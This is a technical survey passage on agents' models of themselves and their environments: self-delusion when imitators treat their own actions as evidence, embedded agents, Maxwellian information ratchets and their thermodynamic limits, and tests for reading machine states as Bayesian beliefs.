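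P(observation | action, past) = P(action and observation | past) / P(action | past).

The denominator is zero for any other action. The model then emits a special failure symbol and moves to a *sink*, a state it never leaves and in which every action produces the failure symbol. In the example, the restricted environment model has five ordinary states and the sink, whereas the unrestricted model has infinitely many states.

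They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one. If two pasts share a joint state, the numerator and denominator above are the same for both, so the same actions fail and the others give the same observations with the same probabilities. Because the joint machine is unifilar, the two pasts still share a joint state after any action and observation that can occur, and the argument repeats. The restricted model therefore never has more ordinary states than the joint model, and it can have fewer. For example, if two joint states differ only in whether the agent presses a button with probability 0.3 or 0.6, the restricted environment model merges them, since pressing and not pressing are both supported in either state. A matching theorem holds for the agent channel, where the environment determines which observations are supported.

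Restricted models are simpler when the environment is complicated and the policy is narrow, but restriction can also add states, because the failure symbol reveals what the agent would do. Restricted models are therefore not always simpler, although Baltieri and colleagues describe them as simpler in general. Suppose every observation is a fair coin toss whatever the agent does, and the agent alternates between two actions. The unrestricted environment model has one state. The restricted model has to keep track of which action comes next, so it has two ordinary states and a sink. Although its name suggests a model of the environment, it also stores the agent's habit of alternating.

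The finite result also breaks down if the controller has a small chance of taking the wrong action at each step. Every sequence of actions then becomes possible, so the restricted environment model is infinite again and, by the theorem, so is the joint model. As these errors become rarer, the information the joint process stores approaches about 2.97 bits, rather than the 2.10 bits it stores without errors. When errors are possible, beliefs just before a reset matter slightly, which is enough to keep causal states distinct.

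A model learned from an agent's own history may be compact because the agent's behaviour is narrow. If a planner used the restricted model to predict the result of three holds in a row, it would get the failure symbol by the third hold at the latest. A neural network has no such symbol unless someone builds one in. It still outputs probabilities for an action that never occurred in its training data, but those probabilities were not fitted to any observed outcomes of that action.

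### When an action counts as evidence

Dividing one joint probability by another gives the right answer for the controller because the controller chooses its actions from recorded readings alone. If an agent acts on information missing from the record, the same division can give a wrong answer, even for actions the agent takes often.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use a game with two boxes. One box, chosen by a fair coin, contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the correct box, and a learner sees only which box the expert opens and what is inside. Each box is opened half of the time and always contains the prize, so the learner calculates

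P(prize | box 1) = P(box 1 and prize) / P(box 1) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

This is a correct prediction about the expert. But suppose the learner plays the game itself by sampling a box from its model. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it will find the prize half of the time. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it becomes certain that the box it picked holds the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

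The alternative is to treat the action as an *intervention*, something set from outside that carries no information about what came before it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the two calculations side by side. With s for the hidden state, a for the action and o for the observation, they are

as evidence: P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) P(s | a)

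as an intervention: P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) P(s),

where both sums run over the hidden states. The only difference is whether the action changes the belief about s. For the learner, P(s) is 1/2 for each box, so the second formula gives a 1/2 chance of the prize.

We need to know the causal order as well as the joint probabilities to choose the right formula. If opening a box caused the prize to appear there, the record would look the same, but the learner would be right to expect a prize every time.

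Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, turned this into a general rule for acting in an unknown environment. The designer supplies a list of possible environments m, with a suitable policy for each. The agent gives each m a weight, which starts at its prior probability. At every step, the agent

1. draws one m at random according to the weights,
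2. takes an action from the policy for that m,
3. multiplies the weight of every m by P(observation | m, history, action), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

An ordinary Bayesian update on the whole record would also multiply by P(action | m, history). Ortega and Braun omit that factor because the agent generated the action itself. The action still affects the update because the observation's probability depends on it. They derive the rule by finding the agent that stays closest on average, in relative entropy, to the policy designed for the true environment, when past actions are treated as interventions. The rule does not maximise a utility, as *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) points out. Any goals enter through the policies the designer supplies.

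Ortega and colleagues test the difference on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator doesn't know which arm is best, so it begins with probability 0.2 for each. Suppose it pulls arm 3. Its belief that arm 3 is the best then becomes:

| Result | Action as an intervention | Action as evidence |
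|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 pays | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Arm 3 pays nothing | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The mistake is in the second row. The pull gave no reward, yet an imitator that counts its own action as evidence becomes more confident in arm 3. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the failure divides them by only 3, so the odds double. Every pull therefore makes the imitator more likely to pull the same arm again, whatever the result. In one run of twenty rounds, such an imitator pulled the same inferior arm nineteen times and collected five rewards. Ortega and colleagues print three runs for this method, and the imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of them. It came to favour the best arm in all three runs that treated its actions as interventions.

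The two methods agree if every m on the list gives the action the same probability, because the extra factor then cancels. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) gives the example of a single deterministic policy, which covers the reset-and-hold controller. Ortega and colleagues add that the error will be small if observations quickly reveal what the expert knew.

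Leaving out the extra factor doesn't guarantee success. Ortega and Braun describe two possible environments that differ only in a region the current policy never visits. While the agent keeps that policy, it can't use its observations to tell them apart. This is the support problem again, and the agent can solve it only by acting differently.

Another remedy is to train the model on its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeated retraining removes self-delusions, and they confirm it with small transformers on simple games. In the box game, this works because once the record consists of uninformed choices, each box contains the prize only half of the time, so conditioning on the choice gives the correct answer.

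### An agent inside its own model

The joint process includes the agent among the things to predict, which appeals to researchers who study *embedded* agents, those that are part of the world they reason about. It can represent correlations between what the agent does and what happens elsewhere, which a model with actions as free inputs leaves out. But it doesn't mark which of its symbols are choices. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) constructs a joint model that covers a very broad class of computable interactions, and says that it becomes a first-person agent only when given a rule that updates beliefs on observations and not on the agent's own actions. Since any joint process can be read as interacting agents, the boundary between agent and world comes from this update rule rather than from the joint probabilities.

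Other researchers want an agent's own actions to count as evidence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent. They defend this approach with a game against an exact copy of oneself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects the copy to choose the same, so cooperating would earn it 2 points and defecting 1. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention holds its belief about the copy fixed. If that belief gives probability q to cooperation, cooperating earns 2q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so the agent defects.

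The evidential agent makes the same calculation as the deluded imitator, but their situations differ. The correlation between the expert's choice and the prize disappeared when the imitator took over, whereas an exact copy will make the same choice as the agent. The deluded imitator is therefore wrong about the facts. The dispute over the copy remains even when everyone agrees on the facts, because causal decision theorists deny that a correlation the agent can't influence is a reason to act.

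A joint model also can't be used to evaluate unsupported actions, meaning those it gives probability zero. When the reset-and-hold controller is about to reset, for example, the model gives holding probability zero, so the expected result of holding is 0/0. An agent that predicts itself perfectly therefore can't evaluate its alternatives. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues require the model to give every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues make a similar assumption, which they call a *grain of uncertainty*, and including one hypothesis in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it. The expected result can then be calculated, but for an action the agent never takes, it depends on the prior rather than on experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge to the best policy according to their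 own model, even if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found a related weakness in a version of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The usual AIXI treats its actions as inputs, but this version predicts actions and observations together, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the actions well, even if it predicts the observations less well. When the environment returns each action as the next observation, some sequences of actions keep the predictor from ever settling on that rule. These sequences are a worst case, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the agent would ever produce one. A standard adjustment that makes the predictor's probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment,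 whatever the actions.

A joint model also predicts the agent's future actions, but these predictions may describe a different agent. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half of the time, and anything else loses. If a model learns from random players and then imitates the winners, it opens with a diamond only 1/3 of the time, because most random players who open with a diamond later choose a heart and lose. The imitator always follows a first diamond with two more, so it would win every time it opened with one. It does so too rarely because the model predicts the later moves of random players. Retraining on the imitator's own games raises the share of diamond openings to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and eventually towards 1.

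An agent must also have enough memory to hold a joint model if it is to use one. The reset-and-hold controller has three memory states and the joint process has five, so the controller can't store the model that predicts its own loop. In particular, it doesn't remember whether the reading after the last reset was a 0 or a 1. A designer could add two memory states so that the controller could track all five states of the joint process. If it still chose actions as before, its agent channel would still have three causal states, and nobody could detect the larger model from its behaviour.

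## Information ratchets: transducers that turn structure into work

An *information ratchet* is a physical transducer that reads a sequence of symbols, changes some of them, and can turn heat into work in the process. Extra memory can give it an energy advantage. Crutchfield and two colleagues developed the idea partly to give physical form to an old principle about how complicated a controller has to be.

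### Ashby's law

W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in cybernetics (the mid-century science of control), called this principle the *law of requisite variety*. It holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances it must counter. *Cybernetics • Requisite Variety • Selection 12* (2020) reprints the rules of a game Ashby used to illustrate the law. Player D picks a row of a table. Player R sees the row, picks a column, and wins if the cell where they meet contains an *a*.

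| D's choice | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R can't use γ, D wins by picking 3. No column contains the same letter twice, so R can't use one response to get an *a* against two different disturbances.

The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a general formula for variety measured in bits. The variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances, minus the variety of responses, minus a constant for *buffering*, which absorbs disturbances without any response. With eight possible disturbances (3 bits), two responses (1 bit) and no buffering, at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain possible.

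The law holds only if the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes, as in the table. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a limited tautology that ignores many contrary cases, such as a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The law also concerns only the number of responses. A separate result, the good regulator theorem, addresses whether a good controller must contain a model of what it controls.

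In *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016) similarly ask how much of its environment's structure a device must store in memory to extract energy from that environment.

### A demon with a tape

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a trapdoor between two halves of a box of gas. It lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, so one half heats up and the other cools. An engine could run on the temperature difference, even though no work was done to create it. This seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics.

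The usual resolution is that the demon has to store what it learns about the molecules. According to *Landauer's bound*, erasing one bit of memory at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A Demon that remembers* (2026) describes a single-molecule version in which the demon gains kT ln 2 of work by knowing where the molecule is and uses at least as much to reset its memory.

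A demon with an endless supply of blank memory would never have to erase anything. An ordered sequence of symbols can therefore serve as fuel. In *Identifying Functional Thermodynamics in Autonomous Maxwellian Ratchets* (Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield, 2015), a ratchet with a few internal states moves along a tape of 0s and 1s, in contact with a heat bath and a weight that it can raise or lower. Each step has three parts:

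1. The ratchet, in state x, meets a cell that contains the symbol y.
2. Heat makes the pair (x, y) jump at random to a new pair (x′, y′).
3. The ratchet moves to the next cell and leaves y′ behind as its output.

The jump probabilities M make the ratchet a transducer. They must also obey *detailed balance*, which ties them to energy:

M(x, y → x′, y′) / M(x′, y′ → x, y) = e^(−ΔE/kT),

where ΔE is the energy of the new pair minus that of the old one. A jump to a higher energy is possible but less likely than the reverse jump, and the heat bath supplies the energy. In the third part of the step, the symbol next to the ratchet changes without a jump. If this lowers the energy of the pair, the difference goes into raising the weight. If it raises the energy, the weight has to drop.

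The simplest case is a tape of 1s and a ratchet with one state. Suppose a 0 next to the ratchet has kT more energy than a 1, and the ratchet turns a 1 into a 0 with probability 1/e. Each time this happens, the ratchet and cell take kT of heat from the bath. The next cell contains a 1, so when the tape moves on, the energy falls by kT and the weight gains that amount. The average gain is kT/e, or about 0.37 kT, per symbol, and the output is a random mixture of 0s and 1s.

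For any ratchet with a steady state, the average work per symbol is

W = kT Σ π(x, y) M(x, y → x′, y′) ln [M(x′, y′ → x, y) / M(x, y → x′, y′)],

where the sum covers all jumps and π(x, y) is the long-run probability that the ratchet is in state x when it meets the symbol y. The logarithm times kT is the heat that the jump absorbs. A finite ratchet can't keep storing energy, so on average the heat it takes in equals the work it gives out.

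### Two limits on the work

Boyd and colleagues prove a limit that they call the *information-processing second law*. If h is the entropy rate of the input and h′ that of the output, then

W ≤ kT ln 2 × (h′ − h).

A ratchet can gain work only by making the sequence more random, and reducing its randomness costs work. Earlier treatments often used the entropy of single symbols, H₁, instead of the entropy rate:

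W ≤ kT ln 2 × (H₁′ − H₁).

The single-symbol entropy is much easier to calculate, but it ignores every relation between one symbol and another. Boyd and colleagues work out when this matters:

| Input | Ratchet | Which limit to use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent symbols | No memory | The two are the same |
| Independent symbols | Memory | Both hold; the entropy-rate limit is at least as tight |
| Correlated symbols | No memory | Both hold; the single-symbol limit is at least as tight |
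| Correlated symbols | Memory | Only the entropy-rate limit always holds |

A numerical example of the second row shows how the single-symbol limit can mislead. Each input symbol is independently 0 with probability 0.9. The ratchet alternates between two states. In one it leaves 0s unchanged and turns 70% of 1s into 0s, and in the other it leaves 1s unchanged and turns 10% of 0s into 1s. The probability that an output symbol is 0 therefore alternates between 0.97 and 0.81.

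Over the whole tape, 89% of the symbols are 0s, so single symbols have become slightly more random. The single-symbol limit would therefore allow a gain of up to 0.021 kT per symbol. But the entropy rate has fallen from 0.469 to 0.448 bits per symbol, because the two kinds of place alternate regularly. The entropy-rate limit therefore requires a loss of at least 0.015 kT per symbol, and the exact formula for the work gives a loss of 0.027 kT. Boyd and colleagues call a ratchet in this regime an *eraser*. A ratchet that gains work is an *engine*, and one that uses up work without reducing the entropy rate is a *dud*.

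Applying the limit requires the entropy rate of the output. The output usually comes from a nonunifilar model, so its entropy rate has no simple formula. Boyd and colleagues chose a ratchet that avoids this problem. *Functional Thermodynamics of Maxwellian Ratchets* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2020) extended the calculation to ratchets with any finite number of states.

### A tape that alternates

For the input 0101…, the two limits differ completely. Half of the symbols are 0s, so H₁ is at its maximum of 1 bit, as it would be for fair coin tosses, and the single-symbol limit rules out extracting any work. But any one symbol determines all the rest, so the entropy rate is zero, and the entropy-rate limit allows up to kT ln 2, about 0.69 kT, of work per symbol.

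A ratchet without memory can't collect any of this. If it flips 0s with probability q and 1s with probability p, its average work is ½ kT (q − p) ln(p/q). This is never positive, because the last two factors have opposite signs unless p = q. The result would be the same for 00110011… or for fair coin tosses, because the formula depends only on the overall shares of 0s and 1s.

Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Correlation-powered Information Engines and the Thermodynamics of Self-Correction*, built a model ratchet that does gain work from this tape. Its main states are A and B, and it switches between them at every step. The pairs (A, 1) and (B, 0) have low energy, and the pairs (A, 0) and (B, 1) have kT more. Because the tape alternates too, the ratchet is always in one of two phases:

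- In the productive phase it meets 1s in state A and 0s in state B. From (A, 1) it jumps to (B, 1) with probability 1/e, which takes kT from the heat bath, and otherwise to (B, 0) at no cost. The next symbol is a 0. After the uphill jump this lowers the energy by kT, and the weight gains that amount. The average gain is kT/e per symbol.
- In the losing phase it meets 0s in state A and 1s in state B. It jumps downhill and loses kT as heat, and then the next symbol puts it back at high energy at the weight's expense. It loses kT per symbol.

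With only A and B, a ratchet that started at a random point of the tape would stay in either phase forever, and the average over both is a loss of 0.32 kT. The third state, C, solves this problem. In the losing phase the ratchet enters C with probability δ at each step, and it can leave C only for the productive phase, from which it never returns. In the long run it gains

W = kT (1 − δ)/e

per symbol. This is 0.33 kT if δ = 0.1, and it approaches 0.37 kT as δ approaches zero. A smaller δ therefore means more work in the end but a longer wait in the losing phase. Even the best version collects only about half of what the entropy-rate limit allows.

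Boyd and colleagues also considered tapes with errors, where each symbol repeats the previous one with probability c instead of alternating. A repeat can return the ratchet to the losing phase. A larger δ helps it recover quickly but reduces its gain while it is in step. If one symbol in twenty is a repeat, the best choice of δ yields 0.13 kT per symbol, out of almost 0.5 kT available from the tape. This design can't gain any work above a repeat rate of 1/(1 + e), about 27%, but other designs can, even if every symbol is a repeat.

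### When memory pays

A ratchet without memory can't use correlations. Boyd and colleagues also prove a converse for binary tapes. If the symbols are independent, no finite ratchet gains more than the best ratchet without memory, which gains at most kT/e. They sum up the two results as "memory leverages memory", their version of Ashby's law.

The ratchets described so far fall short of the entropy-rate limit because their energy levels are fixed and they make only one jump per symbol. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2017), in *Above and Beyond the Landauer Bound*, consider ratchets whose energy levels an outside controller can change slowly during each step. Such a ratchet can reach the limit, but only if its memory is good enough.

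Suppose a ratchet turns the golden mean process into fair coin tosses. The input has an entropy rate of 2/3 of a bit per symbol, so the ratchet can gain at most (1/3) kT ln 2, or 0.231 kT, of work per symbol. A ratchet with two states that track the causal states of the input reaches this limit. A ratchet without memory treats the symbols as independent and gains only 0.057 kT, so remembering the last symbol adds 0.174 kT per symbol.

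In general, a ratchet that turns a patterned tape into independent symbols wastes no energy if and only if its state contains everything in the past input that helps predict the future input. This connects prediction and energy more tightly than comparing particular machines does. But the ratchet doesn't have to be the smallest predictor. One that also stored irrelevant facts about the past could extract just as much work, as long as its memory was finite and the controller could use all of it.

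A ratchet that *produces* a pattern from random symbols can waste energy by keeping a good memory of the past. Suppose it writes the golden mean process and its state records the last symbol it wrote. By Boyd and colleagues' formula, it wastes (2/3) kT ln 2, or 0.46 kT, per symbol. It would waste nothing if its state recorded the *next* symbol instead. This ratchet picks each symbol one step ahead. When it is about to write a 1, it picks the following symbol at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. When it is about to write a 0, the following symbol must be a 1. Both versions store 0.918 bits and produce the same process, so an observer can't distinguish them from the symbols alone, but could by measuring how much energy they waste.

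A ratchet with infinitely many states can exceed both limits. Boyd and colleagues describe one that gains 2kT/e, about 0.74 kT, from every symbol on a tape of 1s. Either limit would allow at most kT ln 2, about 0.69 kT, per symbol of a binary tape. The proof of the entropy-rate limit assumes that the ratchet settles into a steady state, but this one spreads over twice as many states at each step. It keeps storing randomness in its memory and never has to erase it. The second law still holds if we count the ratchet's entropy as well as the tape's.

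### From a tape to a loop

A ratchet changes the symbols it has already read from its tape but can't influence the ones ahead. *Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth et al., 2025) replaces the tape with an environment that responds to the agent. The agent receives a symbol, the *percept*, and overwrites it with another, its *action*. The environment then turns the action into the next percept. Both the agent and the environment may have a finite memory.

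Under ideal conditions, the agent's average work per round is

W = kT ln 2 × [H(action | memory) − H(next percept | memory)],

where H is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the agent's memory while the environment is responding. The agent gains work if it gives away symbols that are random relative to its memory and gets back symbols that are more predictable. If the environment simply returns each action unchanged, the two terms are equal and the agent gains nothing.

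The *work capacity* of an environment is the highest work rate that finite agents can reach or approach. It lies between zero and the logarithm of the number of symbols. On a tape, where actions don't affect percepts, it equals the logarithm of the number of symbols minus the entropy rate of the percepts. For the golden mean process this gives 1/3 in units of kT ln 2, as before.

On a tape, the agent can randomize its actions and predict its percepts as separate aims. Fiderer and colleagues prove that, for any given memory size, the agents that gain the most work are exactly those that make their actions completely random, keep no record of them, and predict the percepts as well as their memory allows.

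In a loop, these aims can conflict. Suppose action 0 always produces percept 0, and action 1 produces percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. The environment has no memory, so the only useful thing to remember is the agent's own last action.

| Agent | H(action given memory) | H(percept given memory) | Work (kT ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71 and forgets | 0.872 | 0.601 | 0.272 |
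| Chooses 0 or 1 equally often and forgets | 1 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Chooses 0 with probability 0.71 and remembers | 0 | 0.293 | −0.293 |
| Always chooses 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent reaches the work capacity. The third behaves the same way but keeps a record of each action until the percept arrives. This record halves its uncertainty about the percept. But given its memory, its actions are no longer random at all, and it loses more work from this than it gains from the better prediction.

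The main theorem is that in some environments, including this one, no agent of any finite memory size does more than one of three things: gain the most work, predict best, or make its actions as random as possible.

Fiderer and colleagues also study an environment that behaves like the golden mean process but lets the agent influence the next symbol whenever that symbol isn't already certain. If the agent has no influence or complete influence, the best predictors also gain the most work. When the influence is partial, the best agents they found by numerical search remember only some of what would help to predict the next percept. Agents with three or four memory states gained no more work than agents with two.

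This is evidence against a general rule that efficient agents must be good predictors, but it doesn't show that forgetting helps agents with other aims. For example, an agent that had to avoid percept 1 could always choose 0. It would then predict perfectly and gain no work.

### What it costs to follow a strategy

One can also fix the agent's behaviour in advance and ask for the minimum energy it requires. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* shows that the epsilon-transducer uses the least energy of any classical agent executing a given strategy. The proof covers only agents whose memory is a function of past inputs and outputs, which excludes devices that select their outputs ahead of time.

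In the main example, an agent answers one of two yes-or-no questions at each step, chosen at random. If the same question comes twice in a row, the answers must agree; otherwise the new answer must be random. The agent has to remember the last question and its answer, which takes 2 bits. On average, only half a bit of this matters for the next answer. The agent uses at least 2 kT ln 2 of work per answer. If it could wait for a long list of questions before answering any of them, this would fall to 0.5 kT ln 2, so answering immediately takes an extra 1.5 kT ln 2. A quantum agent can follow the same strategy using 1 kT ln 2 per answer.

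*Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026) studies agents that extract work from a sequence of quantum systems one at a time, using only what they have observed so far. To extract the most work in total, an agent must sometimes give up energy now for information that will help it later. In predictable settings, the less certain it is about the source, the more it should give up. The agent chooses its measurements for the sake of later gains, much as the agent in the tiger problem gives up reward to listen. But it knows the rules of the source from the start, and learning them remains future work.

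Agents also use energy to move. *Nonequilibrium energetics of sensing and actuation by a smart active particle* (2026) separately calculates the energy used for propulsion, steering and sensing in a self-propelled particle that steers by what it senses. Propulsion uses the same energy under every steering policy, so only the energy used for steering and sensing can distinguish a good policy from a wasteful one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes an energy estimate for any agent that restricts what its environment will do. The estimate, about kT ln 2 per bit of restriction, is an order-of-magnitude figure for benchmarks, not an exact limit.

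A device that gained 0.174 kT per symbol would produce less than a trillionth of a watt, even at a billion symbols per second. Boyd and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Landauer's bound was not yet the main factor in the energy use of everyday computing. For now, the theory is more useful for defining the value of memory than for building efficient machines.

### The ratchet as a model of an agent

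The ratchet lets us measure the value of a predictor's memory in terms of work, which statistical complexity doesn't measure. On the golden mean process, remembering one symbol lets the ratchet extract an extra 0.174 kT of work per step, but on a tape of fair coin tosses it adds nothing. The value depends on the environment, just as the amount of information a channel stores depends on its input.

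It also depends on choosing to count work as the gain. The ratchet for the alternating tape could instead be built to enter state C only from the productive phase and leave it only for the losing one. Its jumps can still obey detailed balance. This ratchet settles into the losing phase as reliably as the original settles into the productive one, and then loses at least kT per symbol. Its state still predicts the next symbol perfectly, as the original's does, because state A now always meets a 0 and state B always meets a 1.

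Boyd and colleagues call the original ratchet self-correcting, which makes sense if its purpose is to raise the weight. The reversed ratchet corrects itself in the same way, but towards a loss, and someone who wanted to warm the heat bath would prefer it. The two ratchets differ in their jump probabilities, and neither has a state that represents work or a preference about it.

Energy may not be an arbitrary choice of goal for living things, since an organism without it dies. Natural selection could then favour the productive ratchet without anyone choosing a goal for it. Boyd and colleagues suggest that a biological molecule that processes its inputs with memory has adapted to a structured environment. The reversed ratchet is a counterexample to the general inference, because it has the same amount of memory but loses work. To infer adaptation, a biologist would also need to know what the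 memory does for the organism.

Fiderer and colleagues' agents are closer to ordinary agents, because their actions change what happens next. But their knowledge of the environment is built into fixed rules before the first round, and their aim is again to gain work. Fiderer and colleagues leave agents with other goals to future work, but they suggest two approaches. One is to specify the desired behaviour and look for the agent that uses the least work to produce it. The other is to encode rewards as predictable percepts, so that an agent designed to gain work would also collect rewards. For example, an experimenter could make lever-pressing the goal by returning a predictable symbol after each press and a random one otherwise.

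## When a machine's internal states can be read as beliefs

The ratchet that gains work from the tape 0101… settles into a pattern where it is in state A whenever a 1 arrives and in state B whenever a 0 arrives. An observer could naturally read state A as a belief that a 1 is coming, but could also attach any other belief to it, including one about tomorrow's weather, so we need a test for which readings make sense. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) proposes one. When an input changes the machine's state, the belief attached to the new state must be the one that Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and that input.

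### Beliefs that follow Bayes' rule

A machine, in this sense, has internal states, inputs, and a fixed rule, possibly random, for moving to the next state. To read it as a reasoner, an observer adds two things:

- a *model*, which is an imagined world with hidden states h and a probability κ(h′, s | h) that the world moves from h to h′ and produces the input s
- an *interpretation map* ψ, which gives each machine state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hidden states

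The reading is consistent if, whenever input s can take the machine from y to y′,

ψ(h′ | y′) = Σ κ(h′, s | h) ψ(h | y), divided by P(s | y).

The sum runs over h, and P(s | y) is the probability the reading assigns to input s in state y. If that probability is zero, the condition imposes no constraint, because Bayes' rule is undefined for an input the reasoner considered impossible.

Virgo and colleagues give an example with three states, here called Blank, One and Two. An input of 1 takes the machine from Blank to One and keeps it there. An input of 2 takes it from Blank to Two and keeps it there. If the machine receives a 2 while in One, or a 1 while in Two, it jumps at random.

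One reading that passes takes the hidden state to be a number, 1 or 2, that never changes and that the input always shows correctly. Blank stands for even odds, One for certainty that the number is 1, and Two for certainty that it is 2. The first input establishes the number, as it should, and later inputs confirm it. The reading passes despite the random jumps, because they follow only inputs that it rules out.

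*A reading that fails.* Suppose the input shows the number correctly only 80% of the time, and One stands for a probability of 0.8 that the number is 1. The first 1 correctly raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.8. A second 1 should raise it to 0.94, but the machine stays in One, which stands for 0.8. Assigning other probabilities to the states wouldn't help. Since a 1 leaves the machine in One, it must also leave the belief there unchanged, and with this sensor that only happens if the belief is completely certain. Blank and Two would then need the same certainty, so the belief would be the same in every state.

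A reading with an 80% sensor can work if we change the machine and the imagined world. Suppose the machine always moves to the state named after its latest input, and a fair coin chooses a new hidden number before each input. Then only the latest input carries information about the current number, so 0.8 is the right belief after every 1. But the original reading, with a fixed number and a perfect sensor, also still works. State One therefore stands for certainty in one reading and for 0.8 in the other, and we couldn't tell which is correct by measuring the machine's dynamics. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine could settle the question, such as its designer's intention or its evolutionary history.

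Two readings of the same state can also give different predictions even though both pass the test. For example, a machine that counts heads and tails can be read as learning the bias of a coin, with every bias equally likely at the start. It can also be read as working out which of two coins it is watching, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. After seven heads and three tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.67 in the first reading and 0.74 in the second.

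Neither reading has to be true. If the inputs strictly alternate between heads and tails, then under the reading with an unknown bias, the machine grows more confident that the inputs come from tosses of a fair coin. This belief is wrong, but it follows correctly from the assumed model. Virgo and colleagues want to allow for such errors because a good reasoner may find itself in an unfamiliar environment. Causal states differ in this respect because the actual process defines them.

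The test is much less tolerant of imprecise updating. If a device updated a probability to 0.93 where its model requires 0.94, the reading would fail. Random faults can rule out every nontrivial reading. Virgo and colleagues show that if every state of a finite machine can lead to every other state under every input, the only readings that pass are trivial ones, in which all states carry the same belief. By this test, a near-perfect reasoner with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to any state would have no beliefs that respond to evidence. They expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning but don't supply any.

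### Adding actions and a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating a system as a rational agent when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask instead whether a system's internal workings are consistent with such a description. They consider machines whose output depends only on the current state. An observer can read a machine of this kind as solving a POMDP if two conditions hold:

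1. The states carry consistent beliefs about the POMDP's hidden states, with the machine's outputs as the actions.
2. In every state, the output is an optimal action for the attached belief.

Their example uses a POMDP with two hidden states and a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that serves directly as the belief, and the machine's output changes when this number crosses 0.1188.

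The tiger problem gives a smaller example. Suppose a new game starts each time a door is opened, and a machine uses five states to track which door has more reports and by how many, up to a lead of two either way. It listens until one door leads by two, opens the door with fewer reports and returns to a lead of zero. The beliefs 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 for leads of zero, one and two pass the exact test, because the machine opens a door before it would need a belief for a lead of three. If the discount factor is close to 1, its actions are also optimal.

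The machine never receives the rewards, which exist only in the observer's description, so a very different reading is also possible. Suppose the reports are wrong 85% of the time, and the rewards for finding the tiger and the treasure are swapped. Two reports of "left" now mean that the tiger is probably on the right, so opening the right door is the best way to find it. The same machine satisfies both conditions with the opposite beliefs and the opposite goal. If all the rewards are zero, every action is optimal and the second condition excludes nothing.

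Biehl and Virgo also require exact updating, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs. A machine that meets their definition can be coherently described in terms of beliefs and goals, but this doesn't show that the description is the correct one.

### The good regulator theorem

Another approach is to ask whether success requires a model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system that produces an event s and a regulator that responds with r. Together, s and r determine an outcome z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of z.

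An optimal regulator minimizes the entropy of outcomes, so all its responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, the regulator could lower the entropy by shifting some probability towards the response whose outcome is more common overall. We can therefore keep just one response to each event without changing the outcomes, which gives a function from events to responses. Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system, and conclude that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate it successfully and efficiently.

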